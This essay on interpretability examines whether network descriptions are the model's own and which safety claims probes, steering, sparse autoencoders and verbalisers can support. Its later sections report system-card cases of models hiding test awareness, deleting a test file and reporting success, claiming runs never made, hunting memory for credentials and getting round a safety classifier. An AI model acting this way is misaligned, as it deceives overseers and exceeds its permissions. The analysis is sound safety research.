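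To show that models agree on individual features, a test must give a result that would change if a model's representation were rotated. Curve detectors pass such a test, because they are single neurons in the models where Olah and colleagues found them. Koepke and colleagues also mention "Rosetta neurons", which Amil Dravid and others found in vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data. The evidence is weaker in language models. Two copies of Pythia-160M matched better after a rotation than after only reordering their coordinates, and sparse autoencoders trained twice on one model often disagree about its features.

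However, a feature with no match in other models can still be real. The small networks that multiply permutations use different mathematical representations in different training runs, and each network does compute with the ones it has. Conversely, two models could both track whether a text is about rabbits, one with a single direction and the other with a combination of several. Their agreement would be good evidence that the distinction matters for predicting text, but it wouldn't show which variables either model uses to make it.

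## Is one of several equivalent descriptions the model's own?

Suppose two descriptions of a network have passed every test so far. One gives a layer separate variables for colour and shape, while the other divides the same activations differently. A realist would say one may still be the network's own and keep looking for a way to tell. A structuralist would report what the two have in common as the finding, and a pragmatist would use whichever worked better. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because some rival descriptions predict different results on a test nobody has run yet, while others predict the same results on every possible test.

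### Realism

Although interpretability researchers can measure every activation exactly and repeat any experiment, the variables that would explain a network's behaviour are usually not its neurons or weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare these variables to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find. They argue that a network that generalises well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its ur-explanation. It consists of the network's learned computations and the representations they operate on. In their view, the researcher's job is to extract it.

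Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an interpretation explanatorily faithful to the extent that it gets the activations at each layer right, which is a stricter standard than matching outputs. Suppose a network computes *x*² − 1 by squaring *x* and then subtracting 1. For *x* = 5, it gets 25 and then 24. Someone who thinks it multiplies *x* + 1 by *x* − 1 will predict every output correctly, but will expect to find 6 and 4 inside the network instead of 25.

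They use Putnam's no-miracles argument twice to show that researchers can meet this standard. First, networks make good predictions about data they have never seen, which would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded even roughly to the things and regularities behind the data. So there are representations to find. Second, suppose an interpretation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the model uses the information in those activations and that changing them can make it mistake one kind of input for another. It would be a miracle if this interpretation bore no resemblance to the ur-explanation.

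Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which does not follow. Worrall accepted Putnam's original argument but concluded only that successful theories are right about structure, and a structuralist can do the same here. If two interpretations succeed equally well because one is a rotated version of the other, the argument supports both. The argument also assumes that a wrong interpretation would probably have failed. Sutter and colleagues fitted an algorithm perfectly to networks with random weights, so success can be easy to achieve when nothing limits the map between network and algorithm.

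A realist can give up uniqueness in this sense and keep the main claim. The network in the example does compute 25, and no rotation or rescaling of its activations would make it compute 6 and 4.

### Structuralism

Joshi and colleagues suggest a reading of identifiability theorems that is closer to structural realism than the description people often give, in which the theorems recover the true hidden variables apart from a regrettable ambiguity about order and scale. On their reading, a theorem gives us an equivalence class and the changes that turn one member into another, and the finding is whatever those changes preserve. The hidden variables are only convenient coordinates for writing it down. Mathematicians already treat many objects this way. For example, they regard two groups with the same multiplication table as the same group, whatever their elements are.

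Structuralists deny only that one of several equivalent descriptions is truer than the rest. A description that contradicts what the equivalent descriptions agree on is still false.

The class also depends on which tests researchers can run. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, a new kind of intervention on a network can distinguish between members of a class that earlier tests could not tell apart.

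The filings, however, were different before anyone tested them with a magnet, so it would have been wrong to say there was nothing more to know about them. Structuralism is convincing about descriptions that no possible test could separate, but much less so about descriptions that no test has separated so far.

### Pragmatism

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) explain why their team stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. One of their examples comes from Anthropic, whose tests of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could get this result without deciding whether the vector was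 the model's own concept of a test.

The team's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggested the same conclusion. During 2024 they found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but they could not say what the lower error meant for their understanding of the model. They learned more by trying SAEs on particular tasks. They now recommend choosing a task that stands in for the real goal, trying the simplest methods first, and judging each method by how well it performs on that task.

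On this view, two descriptions that support the same predictions and interventions are equally good, and there is no further question about which is the model's own. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to other cases. We can expect it to carry over only if we have ruled out descriptions that would also succeed on the task but fail elsewhere. The DeepMind team themselves give the example of a lie detector that only catches open admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss a model that deceives strategically.

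Pragmatists can reply that the remedy is to test the detector on more varied lies, which requires no view about what is real. This works for any case they can test, but the team care most about future models and accept that they can rarely study their real goal directly. The best reason to expect a detector to work on a case nobody can test yet is that it responds to what the model computes when it deceives, rather than to something that happened to accompany deception in the benchmark. So pragmatists also need to know which description is right, unless the rival descriptions make the same predictions about every new case.

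### Notation and disagreement

In Newtonian physics, adding the same constant velocity to everything changes no acceleration, so no mechanical experiment can show whether a laboratory is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) discusses this case in connection with Robert Nozick's view that objective facts are those that stay the same under every admissible transformation. By that standard, relative velocity is an objective fact, but absolute velocity is not.

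Rotating a transformer's residual stream is a change of this kind. Two researchers who use different axes can translate each other's descriptions and will agree about every output and every intervention, so neither set of axes is more the network's own than the other. Some directions may still be special, as de Varda and colleagues found, but a researcher who uses rotated axes can report the same finding about the same directions in different coordinates.

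Other rivals only look like different notation. In the XOR network, the unit *h*₁ could be read either as OR, counting its values 1 and 2 as true, or as AND, counting only 2. But each reading also implies that we can exchange values with the same label without changing the output. When one input is 1 and the other is 0, *h*₁ is 1 and the output is 1. Two interventions then test the readings:

- Setting *h*₁ to 2 raises the output to 1.5, although both values count as true on the OR reading.
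- Setting *h*₁ to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, although both values count as false on the AND reading.

So both readings are wrong. A third reading, that the unit counts how many inputs are 1, passes because it distinguishes all three values.

The result depends on how precisely we measure the output. If we check only whether it is above 0.5, the OR reading passes every exchange of this kind, while the AND reading still fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this sort of dependence. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only ever interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that the right precision depends on what the interpretation is for. This is compatible with realism, because once we fix the precision, the network determines which readings pass.

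If rival descriptions predict the same result for every possible test, there is no fact left to discover about which one is the model's own. It isn't always obvious whether their predictions differ. Physicists once took the length of a rod to be a property of the rod alone, until special relativity showed that it depends on the observer's motion. People can also disagree about which tests are relevant. Rotating the axes can change how a network learns with Adam, so the choice of axes matters to someone studying training, even though it makes no difference to what the finished network computes.

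### Simplicity, use and weight changes

A complete record of a network's arithmetic is a perfectly accurate description of the network, but nobody counts it as understanding because it is far too long. We therefore have to prefer simpler descriptions, but which one is simpler depends on what we count. The dictionary with separate colours and shapes was shorter than the one with coloured shapes, but needed more active vectors for each input. Simplicity also depends on the choice of coordinates, since the equation of a circle is simpler in polar coordinates and that of a straight line is usually simpler in Cartesian ones.

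Choosing the simpler of two descriptions that differ only in notation is a preference. If the descriptions predict different test results, simplicity could be evidence, but only if simple descriptions tend to do better on new cases. That has to be tested, and it is not always true. The DeepMind team expected probes built from a few SAE latents to handle unfamiliar data better because they were easier to interpret, but found that they mostly did not.

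How later layers use a variable is better evidence, because interventions can establish it. For example, OthelloGPT's later layers can read "mine" and "yours" linearly, but not black and white. However, counting only linearly readable variables as the model's concepts is a preference rather than a finding.

Sometimes no choice of axes fits the later layers better than any other. Suppose these layers use two entries of an activation only through the sum of their squares. Rotating the pair doesn't change that sum, so every pair of axes in the plane works equally well, and the later layers use only the distance from the origin.

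Changing the weights can also provide evidence. Suppose two networks both recognise blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. One detects blue once and passes the result to three units, one for each shape. The other detects blue separately for each shape. Their outputs are the same, but weakening the weight that detects blue in the first network affects all three shapes, while weakening one of the weights that detect blue in the second affects only one. The two networks could therefore respond differently to further training, and using a description of one for the other would lead to false predictions.

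However, the number of weights a change affects depends on the axes. After a rotation of the residual stream, a change to one weight may become a change to hundreds. A rank-one change avoids this problem. It alters how strongly a layer responds to one direction in its input, and writes the result along one direction in its output. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates of both directions, but the change remains rank-one.

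### Taking the weights apart

Some researchers hope to find a network's mechanisms by splitting its weights into pieces. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network in which many neurons across several layers store the fact that the sky is blue. They suggest that one vector in the space of all the network's weights still corresponds to this fact. Removing that vector should change the output only on inputs that require the fact.

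Their method looks for a set of components with three properties. The components must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. In three toy models with known mechanisms, the method recovered them with only small errors. But each component was as large as the whole network, which made the method very expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

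*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*_C*v*_Cᵀ.

Piece *i* measures how far the incoming activation lies along *vᵢ* and writes the result along *uᵢ*.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to the whole of a small language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 working pieces, and the model needed about 205 of them on average for each token. Many had a recognisable role, and the researchers could edit one by hand to change which emoticons the model predicted.

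They also had to rule out a trivial solution with a separate component for each training example. Each component would reproduce the right output for its own example and be treated as unnecessary for all the others, and one more component could make everything add up to the original weights. This would reproduce the model perfectly on the training data without revealing anything about how it works, much like the lookup-table maps that make any algorithm fit a network.

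Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this with a stricter test. For each token, a second network predicts which components are necessary. The output should then stay the same when we remove any combination of the other components, fully or partly. The invented components fail this test because keeping another example's component would usually change the output. Nobody can try every combination, so an adversarial search during training looks for the ones that change the output most.

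The model passes this test only in part. Keeping just the necessary pieces raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, a level the original model had reached after about 8–12% of its training. The divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces change the output a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues think higher robustness is possible but doubt that it should be complete, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference from pieces that play almost no part in ordinary use. They suggest the pragmatic standard of demanding as much robustness as the intended uses require.

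Even a perfect score would not determine the split, because a matrix of rank two or more can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. For example, a layer that copies a two-entry activation unchanged can be split into one piece that copies the first entry and one that copies the second, or into two pieces along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). If every input has only one non-zero entry, the first split needs one piece per input and the second needs two, so the method favours the first. If inputs point equally in all directions, neither split has an advantage. The choice therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

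The results of removing pieces are evidence about the network, because a decomposition can predict them wrongly. The requirements that pieces be few and simple are closer to preferences, and researchers have to decide how to weigh them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes this as quantifying "how much we care about each property". Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is. They regard components that meet all their conditions as strong candidates for a network's real mechanisms, but note that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

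### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Researchers can sometimes find out whether two networks work in the same way without choosing a description of either. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they use a sample:

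1. Make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour of interest. The variants should share the original's interpretation, whatever it is.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same for the second network, and repeat both comparisons many times.

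If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. If *s* is the number of times this happens in *n* rounds of two comparisons, the score is

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

A network that is always closer to its own variant gives *s* = 2*n* and a score of 0. An even split gives *s* = *n* and a score of 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each program into 100 transformers. Four programs sorted the list and two used counting. Transformers built from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

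They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences where the model must work out which of two people received something. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. If this holds up, someone could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one many times larger.

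This method puts structuralism into practice, since it compares whole classes of networks without determining which description of a network is its own. It still relies on some earlier interpretation, because researchers have to know which components they can safely alter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva used circuits that others had found, and a network can have several circuits that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. The comparison also allows only linear maps, so it could wrongly show two networks as working differently if they carried out the same steps using variables related by a nonlinear map.

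## Which safety claims depend on the answer?

Developers now cite interpretability when they assess whether a model is safe to release. Some of their claims are true under every description of the network that fits the evidence, so they don't depend on which description captures the model's actual concepts. Others are true under only some of those descriptions.

This suggests testing a claim against every description that the evidence allows. The evidence supports the claim if the claim is true under all of them, and refutes it if the claim is false under all of them. Otherwise the claim is still open. In the sealed machine, where we knew only that *a* + *b* = 5, the evidence supports the claim that the sum is positive but leaves open whether *a* is larger than *b*.

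Suppose one direction is active whenever a model lies about whether its code passed a test. The direction could be described as representing an intention to deceive or as representing the act of saying something false. Both descriptions imply that an alarm attached to the direction will go off when the model lies about test results, but only the first implies that the model intended to deceive anyone.

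The test is strict, since people often have good reason to act on a claim that is merely probable. It also depends on which descriptions we are willing to consider, so anyone who applies it has to state their assumptions. Here is what it requires for four claims that matter to safety:

| Claim | What every remaining description must agree on |
|---|---|
| "This probe flags deceptive outputs" | Which outputs set off the probe, and which are deceptive |
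| "Suppressing this direction removes the behaviour" | What the model does after the change |
| "This is the model's belief" | Which variable the model uses, and what that variable is about |
| "The model has no hidden goal" | That nothing anywhere in the model amounts to such a goal |

Realists and structuralists can accept the first two claims on the same evidence. The third claim depends on what a variable is about, and the fourth depends on everything in the network.

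### How much each task requires

Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need identifiability guarantees of different strengths:

| Task | Weakest sufficient guarantee | Ambiguity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs or outputs into two classes | Affine | Any invertible linear mixing of coordinates, plus a shift |
| Steering | Blockwise | Mixing within a block of related coordinates |
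| Editing a piece of knowledge | Elementwise | Order and scale only |

Classification depends least on recovering the model's actual concepts, because a flat boundary stays flat and separates the same examples after any invertible linear mixing, as it did between English and French texts. If a second description replaces each activation *h* with *Ah*, a probe can keep every output's score by changing its weights from *w* to (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*.

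Claims about editing depend most on recovering the model's actual concepts. Suppose one coordinate, *c*₁, carries a country's capital and another, *c*₂, carries its currency. If concepts can be recovered only up to linear mixing, *u* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ and *v* = *c*₁ − *c*₂ are an equally good description. Someone who mistakes *u* for the capital and raises it by 2, leaving *v* alone, will raise both *c*₁ and *c*₂ by 1, changing the currency as well as the capital.

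Steering is in between because it often only has to move the model within a group of related concepts, without disturbing unrelated ones. Reporting what happened after adding a vector to one network requires no identifiability theorem, because the experimenter can observe the result directly. The table therefore covers steering a chosen concept while leaving others alone. The table is a proposal, and Joshi and colleagues list as an open question which guarantee is the weakest that works in practice.

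### Raising an alarm

A developer can check a deception probe by measuring its accuracy on outputs with known labels. That accuracy is the same whatever the probe's direction represents.

Anthropic used features in this undemanding way for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's April 2026 system card (the developer's report on its tests). The researchers chose a list of concepts, including deception, awareness of being evaluated and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They found matching features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and recorded each feature's highest activation on transcripts from the later stages of training. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.

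An automated system grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying transcripts that remained. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on.

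Anyone reading that transcript can see what the model did, so it matters little whether "strategic manipulation" is the right name for the feature. A different dictionary that flagged the same transcripts would have been just as useful. However, while the threshold controls how often the alarm goes off on ordinary transcripts, it doesn't show how many worrying ones the alarm misses.

Claims about new situations are harder to support. Two probes can fit the same labelled examples but disagree about a new kind of lie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this underspecification and suggests reducing it by restricting which explanations researchers allow, for instance to simpler ones. Good benchmark results support the claim that a probe flags the kinds of deception tested, but leave open whether it will flag other kinds.

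### Suppressing a direction

To test the second claim, researchers change the model's activations and observe its behaviour. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview, using three vectors related to evaluation. The vectors came from pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent recognised a test, had its outputs monitored, or behaved differently when observed. As controls, the researchers used vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving.

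Suppressing the evaluation vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, as it had in a similar 2025 experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest effect was on the model's willingness to help people misuse it. Even then, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two earlier models without steering. The control vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

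Pushing activations in any direction might change a model's behaviour, but the controls make it likely that something specific to the evaluation vectors matters. It could be the model's concept of a test, or a general wariness that prompts about tests also produce. Either way, the model's good behaviour in tests depends partly on something that these vectors change.

The name of a feature can be a poor guide to the effects of suppressing or amplifying it. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched a running program's memory for them. Suppressing an "unsafe and risky code" feature made this search less likely, because the model did the task by ordinary means and never considered searching. Amplifying it also made the search less likely, because the model more often refused to continue.

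Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it. The ten emotion vectors most similar to it support this, as they all stand for negative emotions, such as disgust, but even the closest has a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Other results were also hard to predict from labels. Steering the model towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission.

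A behaviour that disappears in an experiment may also come back, because networks often have several pathways that can each produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. If researchers disable one pathway, others can take over. An experiment can therefore support the claim that the behaviour disappeared on the tested prompts without supporting the claim that the model can no longer produce it. Testing more combinations of pathways would narrow the gap between the two claims.

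### Two reporters with the same training data

The standard example of the third kind of claim comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. The AI then chooses a series whose predicted video people would approve of.

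Some videos will look good because the actions included tampering with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the camera no longer shows what is in the vault. To try to get this information out, the designers train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" But they can only train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

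At least two reporters would get all of those cases right. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator and the human simulator:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, for example, the translator looks through them for the diamond.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

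The direct translator and the human simulator both answer "no" when a thief obviously takes the diamond. If the thief also fakes the video convincingly, the direct translator still answers "no", but the human simulator answers "yes".

The two reporters have the same error on the training data, so more examples of the same kind cannot distinguish them. If people occasionally mislabel an example, the human simulator will even fit better, because it reproduces their mistakes. Fitting the data therefore doesn't show that a reporter reports what the model knows, since only one of these two does.

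This ambiguity is much more serious than a choice of axes, because the two reporters give opposite answers in the case where we need help. So structuralists have as much reason as realists to want to know which reporter training produced.

An extra assumption might favour the direct translator. The human simulator's answers depend only on what people can see, while the direct translator's also depend on hidden facts, so one could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. However, Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a dishonest reporter could also earn this reward. It could treat the internal state as a random number and use it to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, which would make its answers vary a great deal.

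### Looking for truth without labels

Another approach does without human answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which is based on the idea that a model's beliefs should be consistent. The probabilities the model gives to a statement and its negation should therefore add up to 1.

CCS takes a list of questions, adds "Yes" to one copy of each and "No" to the other, and records the model's activations. It then trains a probe *p* to minimise the average of

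[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get the best possible score on this formula without detecting knowledge. Take any property a question can have, such as an even number of words, and let *h* be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. Suppose the probe gives *h* for the "Yes" copy and 1 − *h* for the "No" copy. If the number of words is even, *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0. They add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the formula gives 0, the best score. If the number is odd, the two values swap and the score is still 0.

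The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using positive and negative film reviews. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values.

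Inserting someone's opinion was just as disruptive. When the researchers randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to reviews, the methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In another experiment, where the task was to sort short texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts her views affected.

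Consistency seems to have contributed little even to the successes. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a standard method, which takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most, was 97–98% as effective as CCS. The most obvious difference within each pair is that one text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", so CCS first removes that difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS then implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. CCS also doesn't identify which of its two classes is "true", because swapping them leaves the probe equally consistent.

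The experiments with Alice resemble the human simulator problem. A language model has to track what the people in a text believe in order to predict what they will write, and those beliefs are as consistent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expected later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty.

### Knowledge that researchers already have

Later studies have been more successful at recovering information that a model does not express. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" language models, in which linear probes recovered correct answers from activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. *MechELK* (2026) looks for parts of a model that seem to carry an answer, intervenes on them to rule out those that are merely correlated with it, and then steers the model to elicit the answer. It found hidden knowledge in 78.3% of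 cases where the model's output was incorrect or evasive.

These results show that activations can contain correct information that the output lacks. But researchers can only score a method on questions whose answers they know, and a human simulator can get those right too. A high score therefore doesn't show what the method would do in a case like the vault, where people are wrong and the model is right.

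In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by choosing what the model knew. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. For example, one model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secrets was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, which requires no access to activations. This is good evidence about secrets that researchers train into a model, but secrets that arise during ordinary training might be harder to uncover.

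*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to change what the model learns to report. It trains a model under several levels of oversight, tells it which level applies, and in deployment asks for the answers that an ideal evaluator would want. Training therefore rewards the model for learning how better-informed evaluators differ from worse-informed ones. But no level of oversight in training matches the ideal evaluator's, so two models could give the same answers at every level they were trained on and different answers when asked for what the ideal evaluator would want.

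### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's recent system cards rely heavily on natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the original activation but doesn't explicitly reward true or readable descriptions.

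This leaves room for the relabelling in Putnam's argument. If the verbaliser swapped the words "honest" and "formal", and the second model read them with the same swap, the two would reproduce every activation just as well. Both models start as copies of the one under study, which probably favours the ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and checked their main examples with other methods.

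Anthropic used a verbaliser to look for signs that Mythos Preview recognised tests without saying so. After excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, the researchers found evidence of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In a control set of about 2,700 turns from real use inside the company, they found such signs in seven, or about 0.3%.

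The control shows that the verbaliser does not report tests everywhere, but it does not rule out that dramatic situations trigger those reports. The audits involved things like threatened shutdowns and attempts to buy uranium, while the real sessions were programming work. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs might be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A separate probe for awareness of testing agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. So there is good evidence that the model's activations differ between audits and ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the difference is a belief about being tested.

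Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a more striking example. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second of two strategies "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run anything. The verbaliser's text for those words included "never actually ran it in the session".

The model may have represented its report as invented, or the verbaliser, which is a capable language model, could have used information about the conversation in the activations to work out that no run had taken place. In that case, the text would reflect what an intelligent reader would conclude, as a human simulator's output does. The examples in this part of the card came mainly from transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, and the card gives no error rate for them. They are useful leads for an investigator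 but weaker evidence of how often the model knows that it is making something up.

Anthropic words such findings more strongly in some cases than in others. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that its analyses indicated the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. In the April card, it was more careful about a case where Mythos Preview tried to get round a safety classifier. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbaliser's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of circumventing a check and did not show that the model considered this wrong.

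### Ruling out a hidden goal

Finding one hidden goal is enough to refute the claim that a model has none. Failing to find one supports the claim only if the search covered everything in the network that could amount to a goal. There are several ways to miss one:

- The dictionary of features might leave it out, since SAEs never reproduce activations perfectly.
- It might be spread over many features, each with a harmless label.
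- It might be inactive on every input in the tests.
- The model might pursue it without having any variable for it, as a chess program can follow a plan that it nowhere represents.

Mythos Preview provides an example of the first problem. In one training task, it had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, although the model had written nothing about grading. The SAE had no active feature for graders.

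Anthropic trusted the verbaliser here and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. If so, a researcher with only the SAE could have wrongly concluded that the model was not considering how it would be graded. If the verbaliser was wrong, it produced many false alarms.

The same card also draws a conclusion from features that were not active. In another task, Mythos Preview wrote a database search that was too broad and happened to return the answer, which it had been told not to look at. No worrying features were active as it wrote the search, so Anthropic considered this an accident. This inference is safer because features for cheating became active as soon as the answer appeared, which showed that the SAE could detect at least one relevant state in that transcript.

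No interpretability tool can currently support a general claim of absence on its own, and Anthropic does not rely on one to do so. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how the company trained the current models, and the results of the alignment assessment. It judges that each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

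Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they would not all fail together. They might fail together if the tests that failed to find a problem in the new models would also have missed it in the earlier ones. Anthropic's September system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing the August report, which attributes the rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

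A complete account of how a model works would give more direct support to a claim of absence. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued one for years, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has moved towards research with near-term uses, such as monitoring models for misalignment that they do not put into words. One reason for the move is urgency, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes.

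### Are missing examples the bigger obstacle?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to detecting deception is a lack of examples that we can confidently label as deceptive or honest, not non-identifiability. The deceptive examples have to be of strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

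Much misleading behaviour is not strategic. A stick insect deceives birds without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. But a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. To tell learned habit from strategy, we have to find out whether the behaviour changes when the other party becomes suspicious.

Language models are hard to classify in this way. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to evade the monitor, or only acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.

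Role-play causes a similar problem. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards a secure facility and must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often suggested AI safety researchers.

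A prompt can also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, so the claim may have been an honest mistake. When Gemini was playing a character from MASK, by contrast, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini once it was asked to stop role-playing.

The same doubts apply to developers' own results. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than other recent Claude models because it more readily followed instructions to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that these claims were false and treated them as doing little harm. It knowingly made false claims, but it is less clear that it was trying to deceive anyone.

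Smith and colleagues have a strong case when the claim is that a probe flags deceptive outputs. With enough clear examples, a developer could measure how many lies the probe misses without knowing what its direction stands for. A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to rival descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes non-identifiability from three other problems: having too little data, considering only explanations that fit badly, and measuring something other than what the claim is about.

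The two obstacles overlap, however. Clear examples are scarce largely because the same transcript can fit an intention to deceive, role-play or a changed belief. Smith and colleagues say that, in the worst case, the evidence may not determine the beliefs and goals of current models. They consider taking labels from a model's written reasoning, where an intention to deceive is sometimes explicit. But a lie detector that catches only open admissions would pass tests on those cases.

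More examples would help less in showing that a model has no hidden goal, because researchers can only test a detector on goals they know how to produce or recognise. The model could have a different kind of goal.
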